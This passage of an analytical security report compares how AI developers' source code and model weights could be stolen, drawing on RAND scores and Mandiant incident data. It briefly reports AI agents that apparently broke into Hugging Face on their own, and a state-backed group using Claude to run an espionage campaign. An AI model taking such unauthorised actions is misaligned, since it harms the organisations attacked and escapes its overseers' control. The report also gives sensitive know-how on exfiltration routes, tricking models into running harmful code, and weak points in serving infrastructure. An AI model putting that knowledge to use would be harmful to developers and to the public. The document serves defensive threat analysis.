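The experts mostly agreed about digital intrusion through stolen credentials and software flaws, and about what weaker attackers could do. They disagreed much more about physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers and human intelligence (using people to obtain secrets). They were especially divided over side-channel attacks and whether some states have a ready stock of zero-days. Most agreed that it was very uncertain how feasible AI-specific attacks are. RAND's scores are therefore most reliable for several of the tactics that carry over from code, and least reliable for some of those that matter most for weights.

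Some scores may already be out of date. RAND gave leading state agencies only a 2 for distillation in 2024, but marked it as a method that could change very rapidly. If the accusations US agencies made in September 2026 are right, well-equipped companies can now distil models routinely (the accusations are also covered in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). A low score could still be fair if success means matching the original model.

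### Do the scores differ for code?

Neither RAND study scores source code separately. The closest comparison is with algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assessed against the same five classes of attacker. Their experts answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. They describe the results only in words, and the appendix they cite for the full scores is about compartmentalisation instead.

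For both targets, the experts thought that even amateurs had some chance of deceiving staff or using exposed credentials, attacks that depend mainly on the victim's mistakes. The two studies differ most on how well amateurs can use human intelligence, which means getting information or access through people. For weights, RAND gave amateurs a score of 1 for bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. For insights, the experts rated human intelligence as highly feasible for every class of attacker, because someone who gets a researcher talking at a conference may learn something valuable.

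The two studies also differ over software suppliers. The study of weights gave amateurs a 1 for attacks through code that the victim incorporates into its own, while the experts on insights rated such attacks highly for every class of attacker. This difference is harder to explain by the target, since a poisoned component can give a foothold whatever the thief wants. It may come from the choice of experts, the different rating methods, or the gap of a year or more between the studies.

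### Getting in

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Intruders entered through software flaws in 32 per cent of cases and through voice phishing, which is deceiving someone in a live conversation, in 11 per cent. Email phishing fell from 14 per cent in 2024 to 6 per cent. In another 10 per cent, an earlier compromise had already given them access (Kutscher, 2026). Intruders can use these routes whether they want a company's code, its weights or a ransom.

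Voice phishing often targets the help desks that restore employees' access to their accounts. AI developers have help desks like any other company, and email filters do little against a convincing caller. RAND's scores for deceiving staff are among the highest in its catalogue. Lapsus$ similarly concentrated on obtaining employees' logins.

Intruders can steal a session token, a piece of data that keeps someone logged in, instead of asking for a password. Kutscher describes groups that collect long-lived tokens to get around ordinary login checks. Stolen tokens work equally well against an AI company, but they expire sooner if it requires frequent fresh logins, as Anthropic does for powerful cloud accounts. This rule is easier to impose on the few accounts that can open weights than on every developer's access to code.

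Internet-facing equipment includes the routers and gateways that employees use to connect from outside. Much of it cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Installing updates promptly is not enough to protect it, because Kutscher also reports an estimate that attackers began exploiting flaws, on average, seven days before the maker released a fix. F5's intruders reportedly entered through equipment of this kind. An AI developer that serves customers online cannot disconnect everything from the internet.

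Intruders can get around a victim's defences by attacking its suppliers. Kutscher describes attackers who broke into online software providers, took the keys stored there and used them to steal data from the providers' customers. Machine learning also has its own suppliers. In December 2022, attackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used program for building and training models, and extracted sensitive data from infected systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite this as an example of a supply chain attack. A malicious component in training or inference software could give an attacker a starting point much closer to the weights than a developer's laptop would.

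Recruited insiders also remain useful for stealing weights, but attackers need to recruit different people. Almost any developer can copy code, whereas stealing weights requires one of the few people with access to them, or someone who can weaken a security control for an accomplice. Experts in both RAND studies considered insiders a major risk. RAND rated bribery at 4 even for OC3 attackers, but rated planting a job candidate at 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

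North Korea has placed IT workers in foreign companies by having them apply under false identities. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, these workers went undetected for a median of 122 days. Placing someone near a frontier model's weights may be harder, because a remote contractor may have no access to them and a new employee may have to wait years for a more trusted position.

### From the first account to the weights

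An intruder with a developer's login may have reached the source code already. To reach weights, the same intruder has to find where the company stores them, obtain an account or machine that can read them, and perhaps defeat a rule that two people must approve access. If each of these three steps carried an independent 20 per cent risk of discovery, the defender would have about a 49 per cent chance of noticing the intruder before the weights were within reach:

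1 − (1 − 0.2)^3 = 0.49

With only one such step, the chance would be 20 per cent. These percentages are invented, and the defender would gain less from steps that share a blind spot. Many companies also have weak internal barriers, which is consistent with RAND's score of 5 for expanding access after entry for every class from OC3 upwards. A company that lets every researcher's account read its checkpoints loses most of the defensive advantage that weights have over code.

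Speed matters more at this stage when the target is code. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to others. Mandiant found that the median time to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. If the first infected machine is a laptop with a clone of the repository, the second group may have the code before anyone reads the alert. When the target is weights, the company still has some time if it treats a minor infection as the possible start of something worse.

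Intruders often gather files in one place before they send them out. A few source files attract little attention, but a terabyte of weights may fill a disk or put an unusual load on the internal network. Large transfers between inference servers are routine, so the arrival of a complete checkpoint on a machine that never runs models may be a better warning sign than the volume of data moved.

An intruder who controls a server that already holds a complete copy of the weights does not need to gather the files. The defender then has no chance to notice that step, but the intruder must first compromise a better-protected machine.

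### How long intruders stay

The median dwell time across all Mandiant investigations was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. It was 122 days for both espionage and the North Korean workers. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, malware that gives intruders lasting hidden access, averaged 393 days, far longer than the 90 days that companies commonly keep their logs.

The overall median is a poor guide to how a state would go about stealing weights. It includes criminals who announce themselves to demand money, and in 14 per cent of Mandiant's cases the attackers told the victim about the intrusion. The espionage figure is more relevant, but both figures cover only intruders whom someone discovered.

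At 1 Mbit/s, an intruder could send out about 1.3 TB in 122 days, more than the 1 TB model in the earlier example. But if the intruder needed the first 60 days to reach the weights, the remaining 62 would be enough to send only about two thirds of the model, and an arbitrary two thirds might be worth little. Those 62 days would be more than enough to send the 40 GB of source code or the 144 GB compressed copy of the model.

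A slow transfer also risks delivering an outdated model. Anthropic's most restricted model was Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5 by August. An intruder who spent those months copying the older model could not complete the copy with pieces of the newer one, because training changes weights throughout the network. Source code changes more gradually, and old files often remain useful alongside new ones.

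A long stay in a network helps a weight thief mainly to prepare. F5's intruders reportedly did almost nothing for more than a year, and an intruder at an AI developer could likewise keep hidden access until a model worth stealing appeared. The transfer would then have to be fast, which makes it easier to notice if the company limits outgoing data.

### What an insider can carry

An employee can remember an insight but not a set of weights. Writing down a trillion weights at one per second, without a break, would take more than 31,000 years. An insider stealing weights must therefore copy files, as Ding did with Google's documents, but on a far larger scale.

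This makes departing staff less of a threat to weights than to insights. A company can close a former employee's accounts on the last day, but it cannot remove what the person knows, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some former employees may not recognise their knowledge as a trade secret. A former employee's remaining value to a weight thief is knowledge of the company's defences, such as which storage system has the loosest controls, and this could help an intruder long after the employee has left.

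### Stolen code as a step towards weights

An AI developer's code may show how its systems fit together, including where the training software saves checkpoints and which accounts can read them, and it may contain working credentials. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues quote an estimate from the earlier RAND study that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes saved on GitHub contain unprotected secrets. At that rate, a history of 100,000 changes would include 550 with secrets. A company that scans its code should have far fewer, as Microsoft's check after the SolarWinds intrusion suggests, and many of the secrets would no longer work, but an intruder needs only one that still gives access to something important.

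Developers' tools can expose such secrets too. In 2025, a researcher disclosed CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's AI assistant that let attackers extract code and secrets from private repositories, including keys to Amazon's cloud service. An attacker could use such a key to read stored checkpoints if the company had given the key that permission. Mandiant investigated malware that used an AI tool on the victim's own machine to look for tokens to GitHub and to NPM, a large library of software components. The thieves could use these tokens to get into other systems.

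An intruder with permission to change code could get even closer to the weights. An inference program has to read the weights, so an intruder who could alter the program might make it misuse its legitimate access. The automated systems that build and release software often have broad access as well. A developer therefore has to control changes to any program that can access the weights as strictly as it controls the weights themselves. Hacktron's researchers did not get as far as altering such a program, since they only proposed a change to OpenAI's code.

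No public account describes an intruder using stolen code to steal weights. The route is an inference from other intrusions, such as Midnight Blizzard's use of secrets in email to reach Microsoft's repositories. RAND's rule for scoring attacks suggests counting code theft as a step towards weights if it gives the intruder access or information that brings them closer to the weights. Stolen code may help very little if it contains no live secrets and the system stays secure even when outsiders know its design.

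### Serving software, cloud operators and data centres

Production servers usually run finished programs and don't need the source code. But they are among the best targets for stealing weights, because every inference server must be able to read the model. RAND gives OC3 attackers a score of 4 for exploiting existing flaws in machine-learning software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think machine-learning infrastructure is probably more vulnerable than older kinds because the field is young. Attackers may need less skill in finding flaws than usual, but more knowledge of machine learning.

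Some models can also run code, and an attacker may be able to get one to run harmful code with a carefully written prompt. RAND scores this method 2 for amateurs and 3 for individual professionals, higher than the other AI-specific methods. Anyone who can use the model can try it. But code that a model runs should be confined to a separate virtual computer, so the attacker may still be several steps from the weights.

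Developers that rent computing capacity depend on defences they do not fully control. *CloakLM* (2026) proposes rearranging weights in a graphics processor's memory to make theft harder. It considers attackers on other machines in the same infrastructure as well as people with physical access to the hardware. The software that serves a model keeps its weights in large blocks of memory and reads them in a predictable order, which can help these attackers recognise them. The paper cites an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a neural network exactly from the traffic between a computer and its graphics processor.

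That result shows that the danger is real, but not that the same attack would work on a frontier model spread over many processors. *CloakLM* also assumes that the server's operating system and serving software are trustworthy, so its defence does not address an intruder who controls them.

The software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones is another weak point. Mandiant reports that intruders who controlled this software copied whole virtual disks without logging in to the virtual machines that used them. They wanted databases of employee accounts, but the same access could expose stored weights. Encryption would protect the copied files unless the intruder also obtained the key.

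Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as radio emissions, are too slow to extract a whole model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider them more practical for short secrets such as keys. An attacker might therefore use one to obtain the key to an encrypted checkpoint and copy the file by another method.

A data centre is harder to enter than a developer's home or hotel room, so the developer's laptop is the obvious target for someone stealing code. Someone stealing weights has more reason to try the data centre, because carrying out a drive avoids egress limits. RAND rates direct physical access at 3 for both OC3 and OC4. It rates evading electronic entry controls at 1 for OC3 and 5 for the top state operations.

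Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes that a foreign government wants to steal weights secretly. A government with power over the data centre may not need to hide. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, armed soldiers broke into data centres across the country. A developer that places its best model in a new country therefore has to consider that country's own government and military, as well as hackers abroad. Source code raises the same concern, but a company can withhold its repositories from a foreign site that only runs models, while the weights have to be there for the model to run.

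### AI-assisted intrusion

In 2025, a state-backed group used Anthropic's Claude in a spying campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work independently, while people supervised the strategy. But Mandiant found that attackers that year used AI mainly for researching targets, deception and writing malware, and that most successful intrusions still resulted from human mistakes and weak systems.

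The two accounts can both be right, since Anthropic studied one campaign and Mandiant studied many. Neither covers 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in what OpenAI called an "unprecedented cyber incident" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). The agents spread rapidly there, which suggests that AI can also speed up movement inside a network.

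Judging by RAND's scores, individual professionals (OC2) would benefit most from a capable AI model. They score 2 for finding zero-days and for exploiting machine-learning software, while crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) score 4 for both. The AI model might close much of that gap by supplying skill and working hours. It would help less with bribery, where the scores are 1 and 4, because a recruiter also needs money, contacts and a willingness to take risks in person.

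Someone stealing code can use AI at nearly every stage, including searching thousands of files for the useful ones. Someone stealing weights doesn't need to do that kind of search, and AI cannot send the weights out faster than the egress limit allows. AI might help compress the model or disguise the transfer, but the intruder still has to get the remaining data out.

Faster early stages could still weaken the protection that the weights' size provides. A company that expects to find intruders during the weeks they spend searching and moving through its network may have only hours if AI does that work. Its staff would then have to recognise the theft during the transfer itself, which can take minutes on a fast connection without a strict cap.
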